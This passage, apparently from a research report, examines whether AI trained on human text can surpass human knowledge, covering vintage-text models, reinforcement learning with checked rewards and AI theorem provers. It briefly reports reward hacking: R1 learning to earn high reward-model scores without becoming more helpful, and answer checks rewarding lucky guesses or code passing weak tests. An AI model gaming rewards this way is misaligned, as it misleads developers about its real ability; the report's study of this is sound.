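Collections of old text can contain more material from later periods than one would expect. Talkie's training text supposedly ends in 1930, but the model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he signed. It can also produce information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later material can get in when a 1920s book carries a 1960s preface or a library records the wrong date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of classical Chinese, describes another developer's model, which was trained on texts meant to predate 1424. That developer later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19 per cent of the documents.

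A leak of that size would ruin a test of discovery, but a very small one could too. Talkie's 260 billion tokens equal nearly two million average books, and a single misdated physics textbook among them could reveal the answer. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base model includes some text from after 1900, and Hla had to build a separate version without it. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the foundation for his physics reasoning models, was trained further on physics texts from up to 1905, and by then physicists had been discussing some of the same puzzles in print for years.

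Modern knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge its answers, and after this training an earlier version answered in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, allowing an example answer only if its words appeared in the old document it came from, apart from a short list of common function words. But modern models helped write some of the questions and select the examples, so a little modern knowledge could still get in.

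Developers can look for leaks by measuring a model's surprisal (how improbable a text is under the model) on descriptions of events from different years. Talkie's surprisal rises after 1930, peaks for events in the 1950s and 1960s and then levels off, which is roughly what developers would hope to see. But a single leaked textbook that matters would barely change an average over thousands of events.

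### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a version of this experiment as a test of artificial general intelligence. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes another version, in which the training data stops in 1901 and the system must produce the work in Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect.

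The difference in dates matters a great deal. A complete library from 1911 includes special relativity and Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. It also includes the geometry of curved spaces that he would need, and the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit that general relativity later explained. Much of the remaining work was extremely hard mathematics. In 1901, physicists already had the puzzling measurements, but nobody had published the idea that resolved them.

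*LLMs can't jump* (2026), by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction works out what given rules imply, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. According to The Decoder, Zahavy thinks language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does in making a diagnosis, but cannot invent one that has no precedent in language. He concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. By that standard, the 1911 test is easier than it sounds, because one of his main assumptions was already in print.

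The history of special relativity shows why imitation in particular might fail the 1901 version. In 1887, Michelson and Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and found none. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's later theory had no ether. Both accounts fit the experiment, so the published results did not imply Einstein's theory as axioms imply a theorem. A model that completes a 1901 discussion with what a physicist would most likely have written will reproduce Lorentz's explanation.

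No experiment yet supports Zahavy's argument that no language model could do better. Anyone who runs the test will need to judge the results carefully, because a developer who knows relativity could sample thousands of theories and pick out the one that looks right, in which case the developer would have made the discovery. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a partial safeguard in *The Einstein Test*. An expert committee would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and would supply a curated collection of everything known beforehand. This would prevent developers from tuning a system towards one famous answer, but someone would still have to keep later knowledge out of the collection.

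### Whether computation can add information

Information theory appears to settle in advance that a model can't learn more than its training text contains. A result called the data processing inequality says that if a model learns about the world only through text, then

I(world; model) ≤ I(world; text)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If someone tosses a coin in a sealed room and nobody records any trace of the outcome, the right-hand side is zero, so no model of any size can guess the toss correctly more than half the time.

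The inequality limits what the whole collection of text can reveal, and that may be far more than any one reader has learned from it. Suppose the odds of a medical hypothesis start at 1 to 20, and five papers in different fields each report an independent observation that triples the odds. A specialist who has read one of the papers should give the hypothesis a probability of 13 per cent, and someone who has read all five should give it 92 per cent. Swanson's discovery was of this type, and it is consistent with the inequality.

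Mathematics is a more extreme case. The axioms in textbooks already determine which statements have proofs, so a new proof adds no information in this sense. The standard theory measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn, so it doesn't count the work of finding the proof. Yet a proof of 1,000 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 50, is one of about 10^1,699 possible strings, which is far too many for anyone to try. Wolfram makes a similar point about science in *Can AI Solve Science?*, arguing that we can know the rules of a system without knowing how it will behave, and that sometimes the only way to find out is to run the rules step by step.

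Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that does take account of the work. They consider only models that run within a fixed computing budget, and look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data:

length of the model + length of the data when encoded with the model

For the best such model, the first length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a limited observer can learn. The second measures what still looks random to that observer. A string of random digits has almost no epiplexity because it has no structure to learn, and one digit repeated a million times has almost none because its structure is so simple. The area between a model's loss curve and its final loss gives a quick estimate of epiplexity. If the loss over a billion training tokens averaged 0.2 above its final value, the area is 200 million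 nats, or about 36 megabytes.

By this measure, computation can create new structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules turn squares on a grid on or off. Running the rules produces stable objects that travel and collide. An observer with unlimited computing power would run the rules, but one with limited power does better by learning how the objects behave. The limited observer's model may then contain more structure than the program that generated the data. This undermines the assumption in many arguments for a ceiling that the best imitator of a source can contain only what went into the source.

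The idea helps explain why proofs and other implied facts can be worth learning, but it offers less support for imitation. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. Their most impressive example, the game-playing program AlphaZero, started from the rules and learned from the checked outcomes of games against itself. Training on text also involves computation, but only as much as predicting the text requires. The data processing inequality still applies to facts about nature. The rules of the Game of Life are complete, but the physics literature leaves out whatever nobody has measured.

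### Whether a model would be stuck in its own age

Silver and Sutton support the discovery claim with a historical argument. They write that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things, one trained on thought from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics, and 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton argue that a model that cannot do this will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes a blunter version by the writer Adam Mastroianni, in which an AI in ancient Greece replies that nobody can land on the Moon because the Moon is a god.

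Talkie's conversation in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* fits this picture. It describes 2026 as a world of railways and steamships, with London ten days from New York. It predicts that a second world war is unlikely, though it mentions tension between China and Japan. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. An imitator may reflect a period earlier than its cut-off date, since much of its training text is older. But, as with Cunningham's question about Venus, the answer may not show what the model could work out from evidence.

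Silver and Sutton's argument does not distinguish between missing evidence and evidence whose implications nobody has worked out. Someone with every book from 300 years ago could not have arrived at quantum mechanics, because nobody had yet measured the light from hot gases or the radiation from a furnace precisely enough. Silver and Sutton are right about that case, since the data processing inequality implies that no improvement in training could supply the missing information. But by 1905 physicists had run and published the experiments that mattered for special relativity. Einstein could get much of the evidence he needed by reading, without repeating the experiments, and a model could in principle do the same.

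Mathematicians have changed their way of thinking without experiments. For two thousand years they took Euclid's geometry to be the only one possible. In the nineteenth century, several dropped his assumption about parallel lines and found other consistent geometries.

No imitator has yet done anything comparable. The fish oil hypothesis, the thermoelectric materials and the neuroscience results were all new, so they count against the stronger reading of the discovery claim, that no learner could discover anything unknown from existing text. But each of them used concepts that the field already had. The historical argument about changes of concept remains plausible but untested. Testing it would require a model trained only on text from before 1905 that could at least pass a physics exam of that time.

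## Judging what learning from checked outcomes adds

Silver and Sutton expect learning from checked outcomes to take AI beyond human knowledge. Researchers agree that it makes language models much more accurate, but they disagree about whether it gives the models any abilities they did not already have from pretraining.

### How the method works

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes its training. *Nature* published a version of the paper that September. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic.

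The model writes 16 answers to each problem, with its reasoning. A program then checks each one, either by comparing the final result with the known answer or by running the code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. (The model earns a separate reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer.) Leaving that second reward aside, each answer gets a score called its advantage:

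advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

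The reward for correctness does not depend on how the model reached its answer. The full run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and about 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

### R1-Zero before and after

During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. That is well above the average competitor's score, though the ceiling claim concerns the best experts. The model's answers grew longer as training went on, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often.

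Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples before this stage. DeepSeek skipped that step because it suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". Guo and colleagues point out that written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. For instance, a textbook proof seldom includes the author's failed attempts.

DeepSeek's main model, R1, provides a partial test of this idea. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the company began R1's training with a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. R1 scored 59.0 per cent on the AIME after fine-tuning on these examples, 74.0 per cent after reinforcement learning, and 79.8 per cent after the remaining stages. Its final score was less than one problem out of 30 above R1-Zero's. The examples made the reasoning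 easier to read but were evidently not necessary for the mathematics, though the comparison does not show that they held the model back.

R1-Zero still depended heavily on imitation. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues believe this training enabled it to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have learned its reasoning habits from those answers.

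To test whether the gains came from reasoning copied from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version that its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Copied reasoning therefore can't explain all of the gains. But a good base model seems necessary. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

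### Measuring what a model can reach

R1-Zero's base model averaged 15.6 per cent on the 30 AIME problems. It might solve each problem 15.6 per cent of the time. If so, it would solve 93 per cent of them at least once in 16 attempts each, and training would mainly have made it more reliable. Or it might solve about five problems every time and the other 25 never, in which case nearly all of R1-Zero's gain would be on problems that the base model could not solve at all.

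To tell these cases apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 per cent. Suppose training raises the chance per try to 80 per cent. Pass@1 rises by 79 percentage points, but pass@256 rises by less than 8, because the model was already likely to solve the problem within 256 tries. A large gain in pass@1 may therefore come with almost no increase in what the model can solve given many tries.

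A gain at 256 tries is also hard to interpret. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, its pass@256 is only 2.5 per cent, so researchers would probably count the problem as unsolvable. If training raised the model's success rate to 1 per cent per try, the problem would appear to be newly solvable, although the base model could already solve it. With any finite number of tries, researchers can't distinguish an ability that is absent from one that is very rare.

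### Evidence that training narrows a model's range

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better at one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models generally caught up and overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

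| Training steps | Solved at one try (per cent) | Solved at least once in 256 tries (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on a single try nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by about 5 percentage points. Yue and colleagues also compared which problems a base model and its trained version could solve. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

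One objection is that the base models were guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of tries in this part of the study, would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer to any given problem. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that a model could guess without reasoning, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. The sample is small, but the coding results also count against guessing, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

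The researchers' strongest conclusion is that the base models already contained all of the trained models' reasoning. They support it by showing that a trained model's answers are about as predictable to its base model as the base model's own more typical answers. But that analysis covers only two AIME problems. The narrowing is also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models did slightly better than the base model at 256 tries on MATH500, an easier set of problems, and three did slightly better on the 821 harder problems.

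Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised a model's score at every number of tries, including the largest. This is a problem for Silver and Sutton's argument, because imitation extended the range of problems the model could solve and trial and error had not. However, the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned partly by trial and error, starting from a base model nearly a hundred times larger than the student. We can't tell from this comparison whether the teacher's advantage came from trial and error or from the larger base model.

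### What decides whether a model reaches new problems

The replies to this study mostly accept its measurements but dispute what they mean. The result seems to depend on which problems the model trains on, how often it repeats them, and whether it gets outside help with the ones it always fails.

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) supports training longer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) mentions evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. The model in the table above repeated the same problems many times, which may explain why the table appears to show the opposite. At 128 problems per step, its 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the 2,000 training problems, compared with R1-Zero's 1.6 passes over its own.

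Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why repetition could narrow a model in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual technical name for learning from checked outcomes, and "overtraining" here means continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. They sampled eight answers to each training problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, which makes the chance of at least one right answer in 256 tries (pass@256) almost 100 per cent. More training on that problem can't extend the range of problems the model can solve, but it makes the model favour the solutions it already writes most often, at the expense of the others.

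Their own training run fits this account. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training problems, average single-try accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Over the whole run, the share of training weight on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight tries grew from 16 to 64 per cent.

When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Under DeepSeek's formula, the model would have learned nothing from these failures. But they score a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0, so failures can presumably still push the model away from approaches that don't work.

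They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.3 per cent of attempts has a 54 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so the problem could switch categories between two tests of the same model. The experiment with failed problems is better evidence, because it changed the training and then measured the effect.

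*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that losses should fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, all eight fail 92 per cent of the time. Training may then commit the model to a wrong approach before the right one has succeeded even once. If this is correct, more attempts per problem should help, and Yue and colleagues found a slight improvement when they raised the number from 8 to 32.

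Another remedy is to show the model how to solve a few of the problems it fails. Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem to find the limit of what a model could solve. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then applied reinforcement learning, and ran the whole cycle three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three tests were AIME papers with 30 problems each, so a few problems could account for much of the gain. The gain also came from combining reinforcement learning with imitation, since the model learned the new solutions by imitating the stronger model.

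In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, can rise without a teacher. They followed a model with 1 billion parameters through 13 stages of training and tested it on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent with one try and from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent with 256 tries. They still conclude that the model learned nothing new, partly because of a second experiment, in which they trained simple detectors to spot planted mistakes from the model's internal activity. The detectors worked about equally well at every stage, which suggests that the model's internal representation of a reasoning mistake had not become any sharper. This is useful evidence, but only about one kind of knowledge. The high score at 256 tries does not prove their claim that the model already had all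 the knowledge it needed, because the dispute is about the newly solved problems.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can solve new problems just by getting better at steps it already knows. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 tries, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) is 0.9 per cent. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 90 per cent, it solves the long problem 12 per cent of the time and almost certainly at least once in 256 tries. The trained model then uses only steps the base model already knew to write a solution that the base model would practically never have written.

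The best answer to the claim that learning from checked outcomes only "sharpens" a model seems to be that greater reliability could in principle take it past experts, since much of what makes them better than beginners is that they rarely make mistakes over a long argument. Greater reliability would not help with a problem that needs an idea the model never tries. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and most later experiments used much smaller ones, so the results could be different for a model the size of R1-Zero.

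### Why the source of the reward matters

If people supply the reward, their limits affect training again. Suppose raters approve of a correct proof by an unfamiliar method 30 per cent of the time, and of a flawed proof by a familiar method 60 per cent of the time. On average, the flawed proof gets twice as much reward as the correct one, so training makes it more common. A program that checks proofs would give the correct proof a reward of 1 and the flawed one 0, however unfamiliar the method.

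Training on human ratings is limited by what raters can recognise, which is often more than they can produce. For example, people can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if they couldn't have found them. Training on ratings can therefore take a model further than training on human answers, but it won't reliably lead to the ideas Silver and Sutton have in mind, because raters can't see their merit.

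Ratings are subjective, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains, while a program can check answers to mathematics and coding problems. To make R1 helpful in ordinary conversation, DeepSeek trained a second model on 66,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and used that model's scores as rewards. DeepSeek's own V3 model made the comparisons in place of human raters. Because R1 could learn to get high scores without becoming more helpful, a problem known as reward hacking, DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

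Automatic checks don't share the raters' blind spots, but most of them are still limited by what people already know. R1-Zero's rewards in mathematics came from comparing its results with known answers, so someone had already solved all of those problems. Such training can reward a new method but not the solution of an open problem, so it helps with open problems only if the ability carries over to them. A proof checker, however, needs only the statement to be proved, and a laboratory measurement doesn't require anyone to know the result beforehand.

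Checks can also reward flawed solutions. When only the final answer is checked, a lucky guess earns as much reward as a sound argument. Yue and colleagues read the trained model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had answered correctly, and for two of the problems they found no sound solution. Those answers would still have earned full reward in training. A program can likewise pass a weak set of tests without doing what its user wants.

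Most fields have no such check, which is the larger problem. For writing and other tasks without a reliable signal, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Even a reliable check may be too slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 improved little on its predecessor on those tasks. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had needed an hour on a laboratory instrument, a single instrument would have taken about 600 years.

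### How much human data the method still needs

Sutton thinks AI should not start from imitation. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises an interview in which they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Their main argument is that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulation of it, so an agent's picture of it will always be a rough approximation that needs constant correction. A model that stops learning after training can't make those corrections, however much text it was trained on. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

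That argument is stronger against models that stop learning than against models that begin with human text, since a pretrained model could in principle keep learning. Yue and colleagues give a more direct reason to worry about beginning with human text. A pretrained model mostly produces what people would have written. When it produces something very different, the result is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps the model near its starting point. This may be why reinforcement learning in language models has not yet produced open-ended improvement like AlphaGo Zero's.

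Yue and colleagues also reply that the search would hardly begin without human text. A model with random parameters would almost never write a correct answer, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. DeepSeek's failures with small models suggest that even some pretrained models start out too weak for this search.

Learning without human data worked in Go but did badly in StarCraft, probably because an untrained program succeeds much more often in Go. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins every game, so even random play produces useful rewards. Proving theorems is more like StarCraft, because random attempts rarely succeed. To do without human data, a developer therefore needs a series of tasks that starts with ones an untrained program can solve by accident and gets harder in small steps. It may be possible to build such a series in formal mathematics, but it is much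 less clear how to build one in biology.

R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason at length without human examples of long reasoning. It still needed trillions of tokens of mostly human text, as well as problems with known answers, so it does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that human data is unnecessary.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to do without any of this. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that in a WIRED interview he compared human data to a fossil fuel, as Sutskever had, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. It also reports that the company plans to train its agents in simulations. In a 2026 announcement carried by Morningstar, *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, the company says it aims for a system that discovers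 all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs.

So far that is only a plan, as is the promise of no pretraining made by its investor Sequoia Capital. Simulations would still contain some human knowledge, because people would have to decide what rules to build into them. A system that learned in a simulation could discover only what those rules imply, unless it also tested its conclusions in the real world.

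The company did not appear to have published any results by September 2026, when Kahn reported that it had recruited six more "cofounders", several of them from DeepMind. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, expects the first result to appear somewhere that the usual AI leaderboards don't cover, which would make it hard to compare with language models. The most informative result would be on a task that both kinds of system can attempt and outsiders can check, with published figures for how much computation each used.

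## Applying the tests to mathematics

Mathematics has little human text compared with what a training run uses, but it has the most reliable way of checking an answer. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and previously accepted theorems. The proof must be written in a formal language the program can read, which in AI research is usually Lean. Silver and Sutton's argument should therefore look strongest in mathematics.

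### How much mathematics people have written

*Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) puts mathematics at less than 1 per cent of Common Crawl and describes a collection of 133 billion tokens of it, taken from pages captured between 2014 and 2024. *MegaMath* (2025) describes a larger collection, with 264 billion tokens of web text. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model whose developers combined MegaMath with several other collections to reach about 344 billion tokens, including some software-generated questions and answers.

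Research papers provide much less text. Of the 55 billion tokens in ProofPile-2, an older collection, about 29 billion come from research preprints, many of them in physics and computer science. The rest come from web pages (14.7 billion) and mathematical code (11 billion).

Formal proofs are even scarcer. The main archive of Lean proofs, mathlib, held 257,563 theorems in 2.18 million lines of code in February 2026, according to *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026). At roughly 20 tokens per line, that is 44 million tokens, or about 300 average books. Models have already written far more than this. *OProver* (2026) describes a Lean collection of 51.8 billion tokens, drawn from public sources and a model's own proofs, though the count also includes prompts and reasoning.

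The table compares these collections with a training run of 36 trillion tokens, the length of Qwen3's.

| Collection | Tokens | Share of the run (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| K2-V2's mathematics, all sources | 344 billion | 0.96 |
| MegaMath, web text | 264 billion | 0.73 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 133 billion | 0.37 |
| OProver's Lean collection | 51.8 billion | 0.14 |
| Preprints in ProofPile-2 | 29 billion | 0.08 |
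| mathlib | 0.04 billion | 0.0001 |

A developer who used all the human mathematics in these collections would still need other text for about 99 per cent of the training run. Fresh mathematical text therefore ran short well before text in general, which supports the supply claim and makes the data-saving methods of Kim and colleagues especially useful for mathematics.

The open collections did grow quickly for a while. OpenWebMath had 14.5 billion tokens in October 2023, and MegaMath's web text was 18 times as large in April 2025. This growth came from developers becoming better at finding mathematics in the same archive, or less strict about what they kept, rather than from people writing 18 times as much mathematics in 18 months.

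They had also damaged the mathematics they found, because web pages store equations in many formats and the usual programs for converting pages to plain text often drop or garble them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues went back to the original pages, many of which they located through MegaMath's list of addresses. They converted the pages with software that preserves equations and used a language model to tidy the notation. They then continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture containing 30 per cent mathematics. The model solved 44.2 per cent of the competition problems in MATH when the mathematics came from their collection, compared with 31.6 per cent when it came from MegaMath's web text, which is twice as large.

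Each model trained on about 90 billion tokens of mathematics, less than one pass over either collection, so the experiment compares the collections' quality rather than their size. The two collections also differ in how strictly their makers filtered them. Even so, a gap of nearly 13 points suggests that developers had not extracted all the knowledge in the mathematical text they already had.

Such gains may not extend to the strongest models. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose their pages with a classifier that favours middle- and high-school mathematics. A model that solves 44 per cent of MATH can learn a lot from such pages, but one that proves new theorems can probably learn very little, so by Silver and Sutton's standard they no longer count as high-quality data for it. The remaining high-quality data is mostly the research literature, which makes up less than a tenth of one per cent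 of the run.

### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Silver and Sutton's figures of a hundred thousand human proofs and a hundred million generated ones describe AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for writing proofs in Lean. Seven months later, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, 2025) gave details that make the contribution of human data look larger.

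The researchers began with two stages of imitation. They trained a network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps from mathlib. Each step pairs the state of an unfinished proof, which lists what remains to be proved, with the command that a person gave Lean next.

Trial and error requires problems as well as a checker, and there were too few problems in Lean. The researchers therefore had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million formal statements in total. Many of the translations must have been wrong, but a wrong translation is usually still a definite mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it and learn from whichever attempt Lean accepted. This greatly reduces the need for accurate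 translation, which is hard to check automatically.

During training, the network proposed commands while a search program explored the possible continuations. Proofs that Lean accepted became new training material, so the network got better at proposing commands and the search could reach harder theorems. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations, including easier ones, and trained on those before returning to the original.

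Silver and Sutton's figures are roughly the right size but need correcting. A hundred thousand proofs is consistent with 300,000 steps if the average proof has three steps. The hundred million seems to be a count of problems, not proofs, since Google DeepMind had earlier mentioned about a hundred million formal problems. The published figure is 80 million. The number of proofs could be lower, because AlphaProof did not solve every problem, or higher, because it could find several proofs of the same statement. More importantly, their account leaves out the 300 billion tokens of text and the million problems, nearly all of which people had written.

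AlphaProof's best-known test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Together with a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, it solved four of the six problems (Nature Asia, 2025). AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved. The combined score of 28 points out of 42 earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days (Google DeepMind, 2024), while contestants get nine hours in all.

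So AlphaProof was not superhuman, even at contest problems. It is still good evidence that training on checked outcomes can take a system far beyond what it could learn from a small supply of human proofs alone.

### A prover that learned from no human proofs

The first AlphaGeometry is a better example of doing without human proofs. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, began by generating nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises, such as a triangle with some extra points and lines. A deduction engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry, derived conclusions from each set. For each conclusion, the researchers identified the premises its proof had used. This produced over 100 million distinct theorems with proofs.

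The engine can't prove every theorem by itself, because many proofs need a point or line that the theorem does not mention. For example, a fact about a triangle may be easy to prove only after someone marks the midpoint of one side. In the random figures, such a midpoint was often there from the start. When the conclusion did not mention it, the researchers moved it from the premises into the proof, as if someone had thought of adding it. About 9 per cent of the proofs contained such an addition. A language model trained on them learned to suggest useful points, and the engine then worked out the remaining steps.

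Yudkowsky's list of factored numbers works the same way, with the answer chosen before the question. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 30 taken from past Olympiads:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier program | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with rules of thumb written by people | 18 |
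| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

None of the 30 theorems appeared among the 100 million, so the model had not memorised them. Points suggested by GPT-4, which had learned mainly from human text, helped solve one extra problem, while points from a model trained on machine-made proofs helped solve eleven. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it had to learn the special geometry language from instructions in its prompt, and it is now an old model. But the comparison still shows how little general human text helped with this skill.

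Silver and Sutton could claim AlphaGeometry as a success for learning without human data. It supports their case for trial and error less strongly, because its language model learned by ordinary next-token prediction. Training on examples was enough to improve on the program that produced them, because the examples demonstrated a skill the program lacked.

People still supplied the rules of deduction and the kinds of construction used to generate the random figures. The method also depends on geometry being unusually easy to automate. Even in geometry, its special language could express only three quarters of the Olympiad's non-combinatorial problems. Trinh and colleagues did find one small piece of new mathematics. Tracing back the proof of a 2004 Olympiad problem showed that the proof never used one of the problem's premises, so a more general theorem was true.

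### From known answers to open problems

Contest problems no longer distinguish the best models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since performed at gold-medal level in the Olympiad. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a harder set of problems whose answers a program can check. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

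Astra did much worse on open problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of questions, and Epoch AI collected 68 that had no known solution. Astra solved 2 of them, or about 3 per cent, within the fixed budget.

FrontierMath and the Erdős problems differ in difficulty as well as in whether solving them means going beyond human knowledge, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the latter alone. Someone had solved each FrontierMath problem before it went into the test, whereas the Erdős problems are the ones left over after people had tried them. Even a model exactly as good as the best mathematicians would do far better on FrontierMath, and its score on the Erdős problems would depend a great deal on its computation budget.

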